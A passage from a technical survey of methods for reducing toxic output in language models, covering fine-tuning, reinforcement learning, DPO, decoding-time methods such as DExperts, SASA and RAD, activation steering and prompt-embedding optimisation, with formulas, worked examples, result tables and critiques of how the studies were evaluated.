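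Why should such text detoxify a model? Lu, Isonuma and colleagues give a first-order argument. For a small difference $\tau = \theta_{\text{toxic}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$ between the two sets of weights,

$$s(x) \approx -\tau^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{base}}(x).$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which one training step on the text $x$ moves the weights. A high score therefore means that training on $x$ moves the model away from its toxic copy, much as task arithmetic does. But this argument applies only to GPT-2's own weights. The same text may not move a different network in a useful direction, so only experiments can show whether the method transfers.

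The team generated 640 texts of up to 256 tokens and used them to fine-tune GPT-2 XL, OPT, Falcon and LLaMA-2. The toxic copy was trained on hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. The test prompts covered these four topics and disability, which was absent from that training text. Each table cell gives Perspective's toxicity probability, first for the four trained topics and then for disability. The mild and strong settings of UniDetox differ mainly in learning rate, which determines how far each step moves the weights.

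| Model | Before | Ordinary GPT-2 text | Task arithmetic | UniDetox, mild | UniDetox, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.41 / 0.26 | 0.36 / 0.22 | 0.37 / 0.23 | 0.30 / 0.18 | 0.25 / 0.16 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.48 / 0.41 | 0.44 / 0.40 | 0.37 / 0.28 | 0.13 / 0.06 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.44 / 0.35 | 0.33 / 0.26 | 0.37 / 0.22 | 0.20 / 0.13 | 0.17 / 0.10 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.42 / 0.27 | 0.42 / 0.30 | 0.42 / 0.27 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 0.14 / 0.09 |

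In the strong setting, the text transferred to all three larger models and worked about as well on the unseen topic as on the others. It also took little compute. Training a toxic copy of GPT-2 XL alone took 2.5 hours on one GPU, compared with 23.5 hours for toxic copies of all four models. On Falcon, however, DExperts, a method that intervenes during generation, did better, with 0.11 and 0.07.

The mild setting's results are less convincing. When the open classifier Detoxify scored the text, LLaMA-2's toxicity probability on seen topics fell only from 0.58 to 0.55, and the chat version's rose from 0.39 to 0.44. The strong setting avoided this problem, but LLaMA-2's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell from 41.7 to 36.3 per cent.

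Some of the benefit has little to do with contrastive decoding. Fine-tuning on ordinary samples from GPT-2 also made OPT and Falcon considerably less toxic, though not LLaMA-2. Those samples were already almost free of toxicity, and so was the distilled text, much of which reads like routine news copy. The models may have become less toxic partly by learning to write like a newspaper. In the strong setting, a model trains for 3,000 steps with eight texts each, so it goes through the 640 texts about 37 times. Given the same prompt, the detoxified GPT-2 XL and OPT produced the same sentence word for word, about a new study "released Wednesday".

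### Rewarding low toxicity scores

Reinforcement learning uses the classifier's score directly. The model writes a continuation, the classifier scores it, and training makes high-scoring continuations more likely. Ordinary gradient descent can't do this by itself, because the score applies to a finished text and the model reached that text through a series of random draws. A common objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} \,\right],$$

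where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the continuation, $r$ the reward, $p_\theta$ the model in training and $p_0$ the original model. For detoxification, the reward can be 1 minus the toxicity score. The second term penalises drift from the original model, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Without it, a model could earn nearly the full reward by answering every prompt with "Thank you very much". If that reply has become 20 times as likely as it was originally, the logarithm is about 3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty takes 0.3 off its reward. Averaged over the model's own continuations, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

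Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) proposed *Quark*, a simpler procedure that needs only the ordinary next-token loss and a KL penalty. The name is short for "Quantized Reward Konditioning", where "quantized" refers to sorting texts into groups, not to low-precision weights. In their detoxification experiment, GPT-2 large continued 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scored the continuations. They sorted the continuations by score into five equal groups and assigned each group a special token. The model then learned to produce each continuation after its group's token. For the next round, it generated new text after the token for the least toxic group, and the cycle repeated.

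When the model generates text, the program always puts the token for the least toxic group before the prompt. A developer can delete the other tokens before releasing the model, which makes it harder for users to get text like that in the toxic groups.

On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, Quark lowered the toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.035, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, lowered it to 0.044. Quark raised the perplexity of the generated text, measured with a larger GPT-2, only from 11.3 to 12.5. On creative writing prompts, which it had not trained on, Quark lowered the toxicity probability from 0.610 to 0.018.

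Human raters saw much smaller differences than Perspective did. They compared single continuations in pairs and judged Quark's less toxic than the original model's in 21 per cent of cases and more toxic in 7 per cent. When Quark was compared with DAPT, each model was judged less toxic in 12 per cent of cases, although Perspective had put DAPT's toxicity probability at 0.360, ten times Quark's. The comparison with PPO gave the same 12 per cent for each model. Most single continuations are harmless, so many pairs were bound to end in a tie. The 0.360 figure also came from an earlier paper, which probably used an older version of Perspective. But Quark was trained on Perspective's scores, so some of its lead may come from fitting that classifier rather than from being less toxic.

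Training on the least toxic group alone lowered the toxicity probability further, to 0.014, but perplexity rose to 21.9 and the text became much more repetitive. Removing the KL penalty left toxicity almost unchanged and raised perplexity only slightly, perhaps because the model was training on text it had written itself. Lu, Welleck and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way inherits the biases of the classifier used to reward it.

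### From a score per text to a target per token

A single reward for a whole continuation doesn't show which word made it toxic. Meng and colleagues therefore train a smaller network to estimate $R$, the probability that a continuation will pass the classifier once it is finished, given the words so far. They use $R$ to adjust the probability of each next token:

$$q(y_i) \propto p_\theta(y_i)\, R(y_{<i}, y_i).$$

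After "People like him are", the model might give "kind" a probability of 0.2 and some insult 0.1. If $R$ is 0.95 after "kind" and 0.05 after the insult, the products are 0.19 and 0.005, and the odds in favour of "kind" rise from 2 to 1 to 38 to 1. The result, $q$, is the distribution closest to the model's own whose finished texts would all pass. The training loss adds the distance from $q$ to the usual next-token loss:

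$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, q).$$

$q$ changes as the model changes, so the smaller network has to be updated too. Updating both at the same time was three times as fast as alternating between them and worked equally well.

On Llama-7B, the average Perspective score fell from 0.315 to 0.261, compared with 0.269 for reinforcement learning. On ToxiGen prompts, the toxic share of continuations fell from 23.0 to 10.9 per cent, compared with 12.3 per cent for reinforcement learning. In a second experiment, the team tried to protect the model's general abilities by mixing in Wikipedia text and penalising changes to the model's predictions on it. The toxic share was then 14.2 per cent, compared with 15.2 per cent for reinforcement learning. The MMLU scores were 33.9 and 33.6 respectively, down from 35.1 for the original model. These differences between the methods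 are small, and the reinforcement learning method was a basic policy-gradient one, so the results do not show that the approach would beat Quark or a carefully tuned PPO.

A third experiment fine-tuned Llama-7B on labelled online comments, many of them toxic, and measured both how well it recognised toxic language and how much it produced. Its score for classifying toxic comments improved from 0.910 to 0.966, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the Perspective toxicity score of its own continuations rose from 0.315 to 0.344. With the added KL term, the classification score reached 0.959 and the toxicity score fell to 0.288. A model can therefore learn to recognise toxic language better while producing less of it.

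All of this depends on the classifier. Meng and colleagues warn that if the classifier relies on superficial cues, the model may learn them too. Their ToxiGen results are especially vulnerable to this problem because the same classifier guided the training and graded the output.

### Learning from pairs of answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't need a classifier during training. Its data are triples of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. For any answer $y$, let

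$$\rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original. This ratio shows how much more likely the answer has become since training began. The loss for one triple is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big).$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts $\beta$ times the difference between the two logarithms into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

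For the prompt "My neighbour has blocked my drive again. He is", the preferred continuation is "being thoughtless, so I'll talk to him tonight" and the rejected one is "a worthless idiot". Suppose the original model gives them probabilities of 0.002 and 0.008. Real values would be far smaller, but only the ratios matter. Before training, both ratios are 1 and both logarithms are 0, so $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ and the loss is 0.693.

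Now suppose training doubles the first probability to 0.004 and cuts the second to an eighth, 0.001. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.693 and −2.079, a difference of 2.773. With $\beta = 0.5$ this becomes 1.386, so $\sigma$ is 0.8 and the loss is 0.223. The pair's effect on the weights is proportional to $1 - \sigma$, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$ the same change would give a $\sigma$ of only 0.57, and training would keep pushing the two answers apart almost as strongly as before. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further from the original.

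DPO can also reach a low loss while making both answers less likely. If the polite answer's probability halves to 0.001 while the insult's falls to 0.00025, the difference is again 2.773 and the loss is again 0.223. The probability that both answers lose goes to texts that appear in no pair, which may or may not be civil.

Meng and colleagues argue that when a toxicity score is available, using it directly as a reward is much more effective than using pairs of answers, which show which answer is better but not by how much. The advantage of pairs is that people, or even the model itself, can provide them.

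In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) had chat models make their own preference pairs. Each model first listed the words and phrases in its own free-form responses that it classified as toxic. It then responded to 20,000 ToxiGen prompts. Whenever a listed item appeared, the program stopped and had the model judge whether the sentence was toxic. If so, the model rewrote the sentence and continued from the new version. The original became the rejected answer and the rewrite the preferred one.

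The team then trained each model on its pairs with DPO and tested it on 4,000 other ToxiGen prompts. For comparison, they trained the same models on ParaDetox, a set of pairs curated by people, and DetoxLLM, a set that ChatGPT generated. The table shows the share of responses that scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| Model | Before | ParaDetox | DetoxLLM | The model's own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
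| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.3% | 30.1% | 28.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.7% | 16.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.1% | 33.6% | 30.7% | 13.7% |

The pairs were chosen without Perspective, which makes these reductions more credible than those in studies that used one classifier both to choose pairs and to measure toxicity. MMLU scores did not fall, and Qwen's rose from 60.5 to 63.2 per cent. But the training and test prompts came from the same dataset, so the results provide little evidence about other kinds of prompt. Each detoxified model also still produced at least one response that scored above 0.9 for toxicity, and Llama-3.1's 50 most toxic responses averaged 0.785, down from 0.900.

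These models are from 2024, two generations or more behind current ones, and small by current standards. Other recent papers use even older models. The newest model in *UniDetox* is LLaMA-2, from 2023, and *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), which rewrites toxic passages in the training corpus, reports its main result on GPT-2 XL, from 2019. Wang and colleagues found that larger models were harder to detoxify by continued training, so the reductions above may be smaller in a much larger model.

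Before any detoxification, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could tell toxic ToxiGen statements from harmless ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.995 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, but it gave toxic responses to 39.5 per cent of the test prompts. When Zhang and colleagues had the four models rewrite the sentences they had flagged, at most 0.02 per cent of the rewrites scored as toxic. After DPO on those rewrites, between 8.0 and 21.5 per cent of the models' responses still scored as toxic.

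## How can toxic output be reduced while the text is being generated?

The methods in the previous section all produce new weights. A developer can instead keep the original weights and intervene while the model generates text, by changing the scores used to choose the next token, the activations inside the network, or the vectors that represent the prompt. The developer can then adjust the strength of the intervention without retraining the model, but has to apply it again for every text.

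### Changing the scores of the next token

For each token in its vocabulary, a language model first computes a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Only the differences between scores matter. Raising one token's score by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by $e$, about 2.7.

Word blocking sets the probability of every word on a list to zero. *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) added a 403-word block list to its own method, SASA, in Llama-2-7B. It tested the combination on the "challenging" part of RealToxicityPrompts, 1,199 prompts that reliably drew toxic text from several early models. Adding the list lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.426 to 0.178 but raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7, probably because the model still starts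 phrases that lead to a banned word and then has to finish them another way. Blocking also ignores context. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) gives the example of a ban on "kill" interfering with a sentence about killing cancer cells.

Self-debiasing, a method from 2021, needs no training data and uses the model itself, instead of a list, to identify unwanted tokens. It runs the model on the plain prompt and again with a description of the unwanted text, such as "sexist" or "violent", then suppresses the tokens that the description makes more likely. On GPT-2 Large and the challenging prompts, Ko and colleagues measured an expected maximum toxicity of 0.380 for self-debiasing and 0.267 for SASA, both at a perplexity of about 15.

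GeDi adds a second, smaller language model that can write in a toxic or a non-toxic mode. Suppose the non-toxic mode gives an insult a probability of 0.01 and the toxic mode gives it 0.09. If the text so far was equally likely to be toxic or non-toxic, Bayes' rule gives a probability of $0.01/(0.01+0.09) = 0.1$ that it is still non-toxic after the insult. GeDi calculates this probability for each possible next token, raises it to a power, and multiplies the main model's probability for that token by the result. At the recommended power of 30, a token that leaves the text 99 per cent likely to be non-toxic keeps 74 per cent of its weight ($0.99^{30}$), while one that leaves it 90 per cent likely keeps only 4 per cent. This heavy penalty on tokens that are only slightly likely to be toxic may help to explain why GeDi's text reads so unnaturally in the comparison below.

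### DExperts, step by step

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 on online comments. The "anti-expert" learned from about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic, and the "expert" from 1.4 million that no annotator had. For each token, the program runs both copies alongside the main model and combines the three sets of scores:

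$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\big).$$

Here $z$ comes from the main model, $z^{+}$ from the expert and $z^{-}$ from the anti-expert, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Equivalently, the program multiplies each token's probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power $\alpha$.

Suppose the main model is choosing between a toxic token with a base score of 2 and a neutral token with a score of 1. It would choose the toxic token with a probability of $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, about 0.73. If the difference between expert and anti-expert is −1.5 for the toxic token and +0.5 for the neutral one, then with $\alpha = 2$ the new scores are $2 - 3 = -1$ and $1 + 1 = 2$. The toxic token's probability falls to $1/(1+e^{3})$, about 0.05.

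The expert mainly provides a contrast to the anti-expert. Both copies have learned to write like online commenters, so the subtraction cancels much of that shared style and leaves the difference in toxicity. When Liu and colleagues generated text from the expert alone, toxicity probability fell only from 0.520 to 0.464. When they kept the anti-expert and used the main model in place of the expert, it fell to 0.191, but the text became less fluent and more repetitive.

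Before adding anything, the program discards all tokens outside the main model's nucleus, the most likely tokens that together make up 90 per cent of the probability. Otherwise, the two small models could cause the program to pick an odd token that has a very low probability under the main model.

The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts. The team ran PPLM, described below, on only 1,000 because it was so slow. "Small" and "large" refer to the sizes of the two fine-tuned copies.

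| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of the output | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.09 |
| Further pre-training on clean text | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 32.6 | 25.39 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.28 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.25 |
| DExperts, small | 0.118 | 38.2 | 0.19 |
| DExperts, large | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.33 |

The small copies reduced toxicity as much as the large ones, but the generated text was somewhat less fluent. DExperts also needs little training data. After three minutes of fine-tuning on about 650 toxic comments, it already matched GeDi. It also worked on GPT-3 Ada, which OpenAI offered only through an API. Using only the 100 most likely tokens and their probabilities, which the API returned, DExperts lowered toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111.

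Human ratings again showed a smaller effect than Perspective scores did. Raters compared single continuations and judged those from DExperts less toxic than those from plain GPT-2 only 10 per cent more often than the reverse.

### Scoring each candidate with a reward model or with the model itself

Reward-augmented decoding (RAD) replaces the two extra language models with a classifier that scores unfinished text. The classifier scores the text with each of the most likely next tokens added, and RAD raises the logits of the tokens that score well. Because the classifier reads only from left to right, it can reuse its computation for the earlier tokens and process only the new one.

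SASA, the method that Ko and colleagues propose, has no separate classifier network. They ran about two million labelled comments through the language model and recorded the vector it computes at the last token of each. From the averages of the non-toxic and toxic vectors, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and their shared covariance $\Sigma$, a direct formula gives the best linear boundary, on the assumption that both groups follow normal distributions of the same shape:

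$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_2), \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_1 + \mu_2).$$

During generation, the program computes the vector $g$ for the text with each candidate token added. The margin $w^{\top}(g-b)/\lVert w\rVert$ is the distance from the boundary, and it is positive on the non-toxic side. A softmax over the margins gives each candidate a value $\pi_m$ between 0 and 1, and the new distribution is

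$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(z + \beta\,\pi_m).$$

Ko and colleagues prove that this distribution gives the best possible trade-off between a high expected $\pi_m$ and a small KL divergence from the original model. Reinforcement learning optimizes the same kind of objective over many rounds of training, but for a single token there is an exact solution. RAD uses the same formula with its classifier's score in place of $\pi_m$. The proof covers one token at a time, so it does not guarantee that the finished text is the best trade-off, or that the boundary is in the right place.

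On Llama-2-7B with the challenging prompts, SASA at its highest setting lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.87 to 0.426 at a perplexity of 7.2, while RAD reached 0.481 at a perplexity of 7.3. RAD did better on non-toxic prompts, reaching 0.143 at a perplexity of 6.4, compared with 0.146 at 7.3 for SASA. SASA's main advantage over RAD is therefore that it doesn't need a second network.

SASA also lowered the expected maximum toxicity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, from 0.727 to 0.234, and its toxicity probability from 0.892 to 0.171. The drop was larger than on the base model, and Ko and colleagues suggest that post-training makes the model's internal representation of toxicity more informative. They report no perplexity for this experiment, so the effect on fluency is unknown.

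Their comparison of nine methods on GPT-2 Large needs more care to interpret. It lists a perplexity of 6.6 for the plain model, where Liu and colleagues had measured 25.5, but copies DExperts' perplexity of 32.4 from earlier work. Only RAD and SASA, which the team ran themselves, can fairly be compared with the 6.6 baseline. DExperts and SASA also learn from comments in a Jigsaw dataset, and Jigsaw's Perspective then grades their output, so the scores probably overstate how well both methods work.

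Most of these experiments drew tokens at a temperature of 1. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, reran several methods on GPT-2 Large at 0.1, and two of them almost stopped working. On the challenging prompts, the plain model had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.591 over three continuations. DExperts lowered it only to 0.527 and SASA to 0.579, while RAD reached 0.134. They attribute SASA's failure to the low temperature, which makes the distribution so peaked that small adjustments move little probability. DExperts may have an additional problem if the program applies the temperature before it forms the nucleus. In the example above, a temperature of 0.1 turns scores of 2 and 1 into 20 and 10, which raises the toxic token's probability to 0.99995 and leaves it as the only token to choose.

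A second model can also have almost no effect. In *Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model*, Tian, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer network on safe text and mixed its final vector, at a weight of 10 per cent, into the final vector of each of four fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B. Average toxicity on the challenging prompts fell from 41.87 to 38.59 in the best case and from 46.18 to 46.17 in the worst. Tian and colleagues argue that individual outputs improved more than the averages suggest, and give two examples. In both, the detoxified model continues the prompt with "up the upcoming re-election", which completes the first prompt, ending in "he's screwing", but makes no sense after the second, an exchange of insults.

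### What a replication of DExperts found

Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar repeated the DExperts experiment in 2026 with GPT-2 Small and the original fine-tuned copies. They generated one continuation per prompt from RealToxicityPrompts. DExperts reduced the share of continuations scoring 0.5 or more on Perspective from 4.2 per cent to zero. This supports the central claim that DExperts reduces toxic output, at least for the smallest GPT-2.

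The team changed the original settings slightly because the text became repetitive at $\alpha = 2$. They lowered the strength to 1.5 and added a penalty for repeated words. They did not measure fluency or give the number of prompts, and without that number the zero is hard to interpret. If no text in a sample of $n$ is toxic, the true rate could be as high as about $3/n$, or 0.3 per cent for 1,000 prompts. At that rate, 25 draws per prompt would produce at least one toxic continuation for about 7 per cent of prompts, if every prompt carried the same risk.

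They then tested DExperts on prompts from ToxiGen, the dataset of hostile statements without rude words, and 1.5 per cent of the continuations scored as toxic. The failures included stereotypes presented as statistics and put-downs phrased as compliments. Surana and colleagues call this a robustness gap and attribute it to the anti-expert, which was trained mostly on open abuse. That explanation is plausible, but they did not run plain GPT-2 on the same prompts, so it is unclear how much DExperts reduced toxicity there. If GPT-2's rate was 15 per cent, DExperts removed nine tenths of the toxic output, but if the rate was 2 per cent, it removed only a quarter. Perspective may also have missed some of the veiled hostility, in which case the real rate is higher than 1.5 per cent.

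The study did not reproduce the speed of DExperts. DExperts took 2.0 seconds per continuation and GPT-2 took 0.2, a tenfold slowdown, while Liu and colleagues had measured a twofold slowdown with the small copies. Running three models of equal size one after the other should take about three times as long as running one, so much of the difference probably comes from the implementation or from limited GPU memory, which the team mentions as a problem.

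On ToxiGen the time rose from 2.0 seconds to 3.2. The continuations were allowed up to 30 tokens instead of 20, which alone would raise the time to about 3.0 seconds. The paper interprets the increase as the method working harder on difficult prompts and still failing, but DExperts performs the same calculation for every token, however hard the prompt is.

### Steering the activations

PPLM, the slowest method in the table above, was an early attempt to intervene inside the network. At each token, a toxicity classifier scores the model's activations, and backpropagation, the calculation used in training, calculates how to change them to lower that score. PPLM adjusts the activations in several small steps before it draws the token. Liu and colleagues used ten steps per token, which made generation 270 times slower. In their test PPLM had no effect on toxicity probability, although Gehman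 and colleagues had found a large effect with a smaller GPT-2 and fewer draws. Liu and colleagues had to retrain the classifier for their larger model and chose its settings on only 20 prompts, which may explain why they found no effect.

Activation steering computes one direction in advance and reuses it for every token. Inference-time intervention (ITI), the version for attention heads, was designed to make models more truthful. An attention head is a small unit that collects information from earlier tokens and outputs a vector. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so ITI can intervene at 1,024 heads.

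The researcher first collects $n$ pairs of sentences with the same content, one toxic and one not, runs the model on all of them, and records the output $z$ of every head. The steering vector for a head is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z(x_i^{\text{non-toxic}}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z(x_i^{\text{toxic}}).$$

Because the sentences in a pair are about the same thing, their subject matter largely cancels out. While the model generates text, the program then shifts the output of each selected head at every token:

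$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\,\sigma\,v,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along this direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. Suppose a head outputs just two numbers, with an average of $(0.8, 0.1)$ on toxic sentences and $(0.5, 0.5)$ on non-toxic ones. Then $v$ is $(-0.3, 0.4)$. If $\sigma$ is 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 5, the program adds exactly $v$, which would move a typical toxic output to the non-toxic average. An $\alpha$ of 10 moves it just as far again, into a region that may correspond to no sentence the model has ever processed.

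Steering all 1,024 heads would affect much of the model's behavior that is unrelated to toxicity. ITI therefore trains a linear probe on each head and steers only the heads whose probes best separate toxic from non-toxic sentences. Other versions of activation steering add a single vector to the output of a whole layer, and researchers usually choose the layer by testing several on held-out prompts. Researchers can use the same procedure on a checkpoint from the middle of pre-training or on a model deliberately trained on toxic data.

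Because a model may not use the information that a probe finds, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, rank heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) instead. Let $Y_{\text{on}}$ be the result if some feature is present and $Y_{\text{off}}$ the result if it is absent. Then

$$\mathrm{PNS} = P(Y_{\text{on}} = \text{toxic and } Y_{\text{off}} = \text{non-toxic}).$$

If 80 of 100 texts would be toxic with the feature and 10 would be toxic without it, removing the feature must change at least 70 of them from toxic to non-toxic. The PNS is therefore at least 0.7.

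Nobody can observe the same text both ways, so the team estimates a lower bound from ordinary data. A regression predicts the toxicity label from the head's output $z$ and from a second vector $c$, which stands for topic, style and anything else that affects many heads at once. A separate network obtains $c$ by compressing the activations of the heads into 32 numbers. With regression weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ and residual variance $s^2$, a head's score is

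$$\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_i \left(a_i^2 + 2a_i b_i\right), \quad a_i = \beta^{\top}(z_i - \bar z), \quad b_i = \gamma^{\top}(c_i - \bar c).$$

The first term is large when the head's own output strongly shifts the prediction. The second term depends on whether the head and the shared context push the prediction in the same direction. Computing these scores was seven times faster than training probes for every head.

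Wang, Chen and colleagues describe the selected heads as causally responsible for toxic generation. But the labels in the regression belong to sentences the model reads, so the score reflects recognition of toxicity. Evidence that the heads produce toxic text has to come from the effects of steering them or switching them off. The team does not claim to have identified the model's full causal structure.

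The team tested four chat models with seven or eight billion weights on three sets of paired sentences and used Detoxify to score the toxicity of the output. Choosing heads by PNS gave a lower score than choosing them by probe accuracy in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. The difference was largest for Qwen-7B on ParaDetox, where probes lowered the score from 0.456 to 0.435 and PNS lowered it to 0.381. The "5.34%" in the paper's abstract is this difference of 0.0534 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama-3-8B on the same data, the difference was only 0.015, much less than the variation between the two halves of the data the team tested on.

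Two people who did not know which method had produced each text also rated 60 samples from Llama-3-8B. They judged 24.0 per cent toxic without steering, 20.3 per cent with probe-selected heads and 18.4 per cent with PNS. If they rated 60 texts per method, the last two figures differ by about two ratings out of 120. Steering seems to have helped, but this test does not firmly establish that PNS works better than probes.

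The strength matters more than the choice of heads. The table shows results on ParaDetox with heads chosen by PNS. GPT-4o-mini rated fluency on a three-point scale, where higher is better.

| Model | Heads steered | $\alpha$ | Toxicity score | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none | – | 0.475 | 13.0 | 1.47 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36 | 5 | 0.364 | 13.4 | 1.37 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36 | 10 | 0.226 | 21.9 | 0.79 |
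| Llama-3-8B | 72 | 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | none | – | 0.310 | 9.4 | 1.83 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 5 | 0.248 | 10.5 | 1.70 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 5 | 0.046 | 71.8 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-7B | 72 | 5 | 0.411 | 12.6 | 1.97 |
| Qwen-7B | 72 | 10 | 0.439 | 17.1 | 1.88 |

The lowest toxicity scores come from incoherent text, in which a classifier finds few insults. Intervening on 18 attention heads at a strength of 5 did not harm Llama-3-8B's output but ruined Mistral-7B's, so the settings have to be tuned for each model. In Qwen-7B, doubling the strength made the text slightly more toxic.

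Using a single vector also assumes that all toxicity lies in the same direction. The team tried building a new vector for each prompt from its 256 most similar sentence pairs and blending it with the general one. On the pairs made from ToxiGen, this lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 0.183 to 0.173. However, perplexity rose from 13.0 to 14.8, and the program had to search the collection for every prompt. With only 64 similar pairs, the score was 0.236, worse than with the general vector.

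### Optimising the prompt's embeddings

Before a model processes a prompt, it replaces each token with a vector called an embedding. Saglam and Kalogerias's method, TIDE, adjusts these embeddings until the model's continuation is no longer toxic, and changes nothing after this step. It needs a function, such as Perspective, that scores the finished continuation, but it needs no training or backpropagation.

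Let $X$ be the embeddings of the prompt and $\Phi(X)$ the toxicity score of the continuation the model writes from them. The program adds random noise $U_i$ to the embeddings, scaled by a small number $\mu$, has the model write a new continuation, and scores it. From $N$ such trials it estimates the direction in which toxicity rises:

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i.$$

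Suppose the program is adjusting a single number instead of a matrix, the current toxicity score is 0.80, and $\mu$ is 0.1. Noise of +1 gives a score of 0.85, so this trial contributes $(0.05/0.1)\times 1 = 0.5$. Noise of −1 gives 0.75, which contributes $(-0.05/0.1)\times(-1) = 0.5$. The average is 0.5, which is positive, so toxicity rises as the number rises, and the program lowers the number.

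Each round ends with a step of fixed length against $g$. If the embeddings have turned too far from the original ones, the program pulls them back, because the model has never been trained on vectors far from real tokens. The program stops as soon as a continuation scores below 0.5, or after ten rounds. Surprisingly, the changes were so small that every altered embedding was still closest to its original token, so the prompt was unchanged when converted back to text.

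Saglam and Kalogerias tested GPT-2 Large, Gemma 2-2B, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1-8B, all without safety training. They used the challenging prompts, BOLD, and AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions. On GPT-2 they compared TIDE with six other methods, including DeStein and Toxification Reversal, which both steer activations. The other models were compared only with RAD and SASA, since the remaining methods were built around GPT-2. These are the GPT-2 results on the challenging prompts, with three continuations per prompt at a temperature of 0.1:

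| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.591 | 0.639 | 4.1 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 0.562 | 4.2 |
| SASA ($\beta = 100$) | 0.579 | 0.621 | 4.2 |
| Toxification Reversal | 0.334 | 0.321 | 6.6 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 0.250 | 7.5 |
| RAD ($\beta = 75$) | 0.159 | 0.066 | 6.3 |
| DeStein | 0.116 | 0.062 | 8.7 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.003 | 5.5 |

TIDE's toxicity probability of 0.003 is much less impressive than it looks, because the program keeps going until Perspective gives a score below 0.5, and the evaluation counts how often Perspective gives a score above 0.5. The two researchers acknowledge this advantage and rescored the texts with Detoxify. At similar perplexity, TIDE's average maximum toxicity was then 0.114 against RAD's 0.121 on GPT-2, 0.123 against 0.127 on Llama, and 0.112 against 0.145 on Gemma. TIDE kept a large lead only on Qwen,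 with 0.091 against 0.237.

None of the baselines generates several continuations and keeps one that Perspective scores as non-toxic. This method would use the same scorer as TIDE and need no optimisation. It would often fail at a temperature of 0.1, because the continuations hardly differ, but it could perform well against TIDE at a temperature of 1. TIDE's toxicity probability at that temperature was zero over 25 continuations per prompt for both models tested. Without this comparison, it is hard to tell how much of that result comes from better embeddings and how much from repeated attempts, so the paper's remark that detoxification by adjusting embeddings now appears largely solved is premature.

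### Cost, access and excessive strength

The methods differ most in what they require from the person running the model. The time factors below are relative to the plain model on the same hardware. Those for PPLM, GeDi and DExperts come from Liu and colleagues, and those for RAD and SASA come from Ko and colleagues. RAD's factor would have been lower if Ko and colleagues had used the stored computations that its design allows.

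| Method | Access and extra parts | Time per token | What goes wrong at high strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word blocking | Next-token probabilities, a word list | Almost unchanged | Harmless uses disappear and sentences take odd turns |
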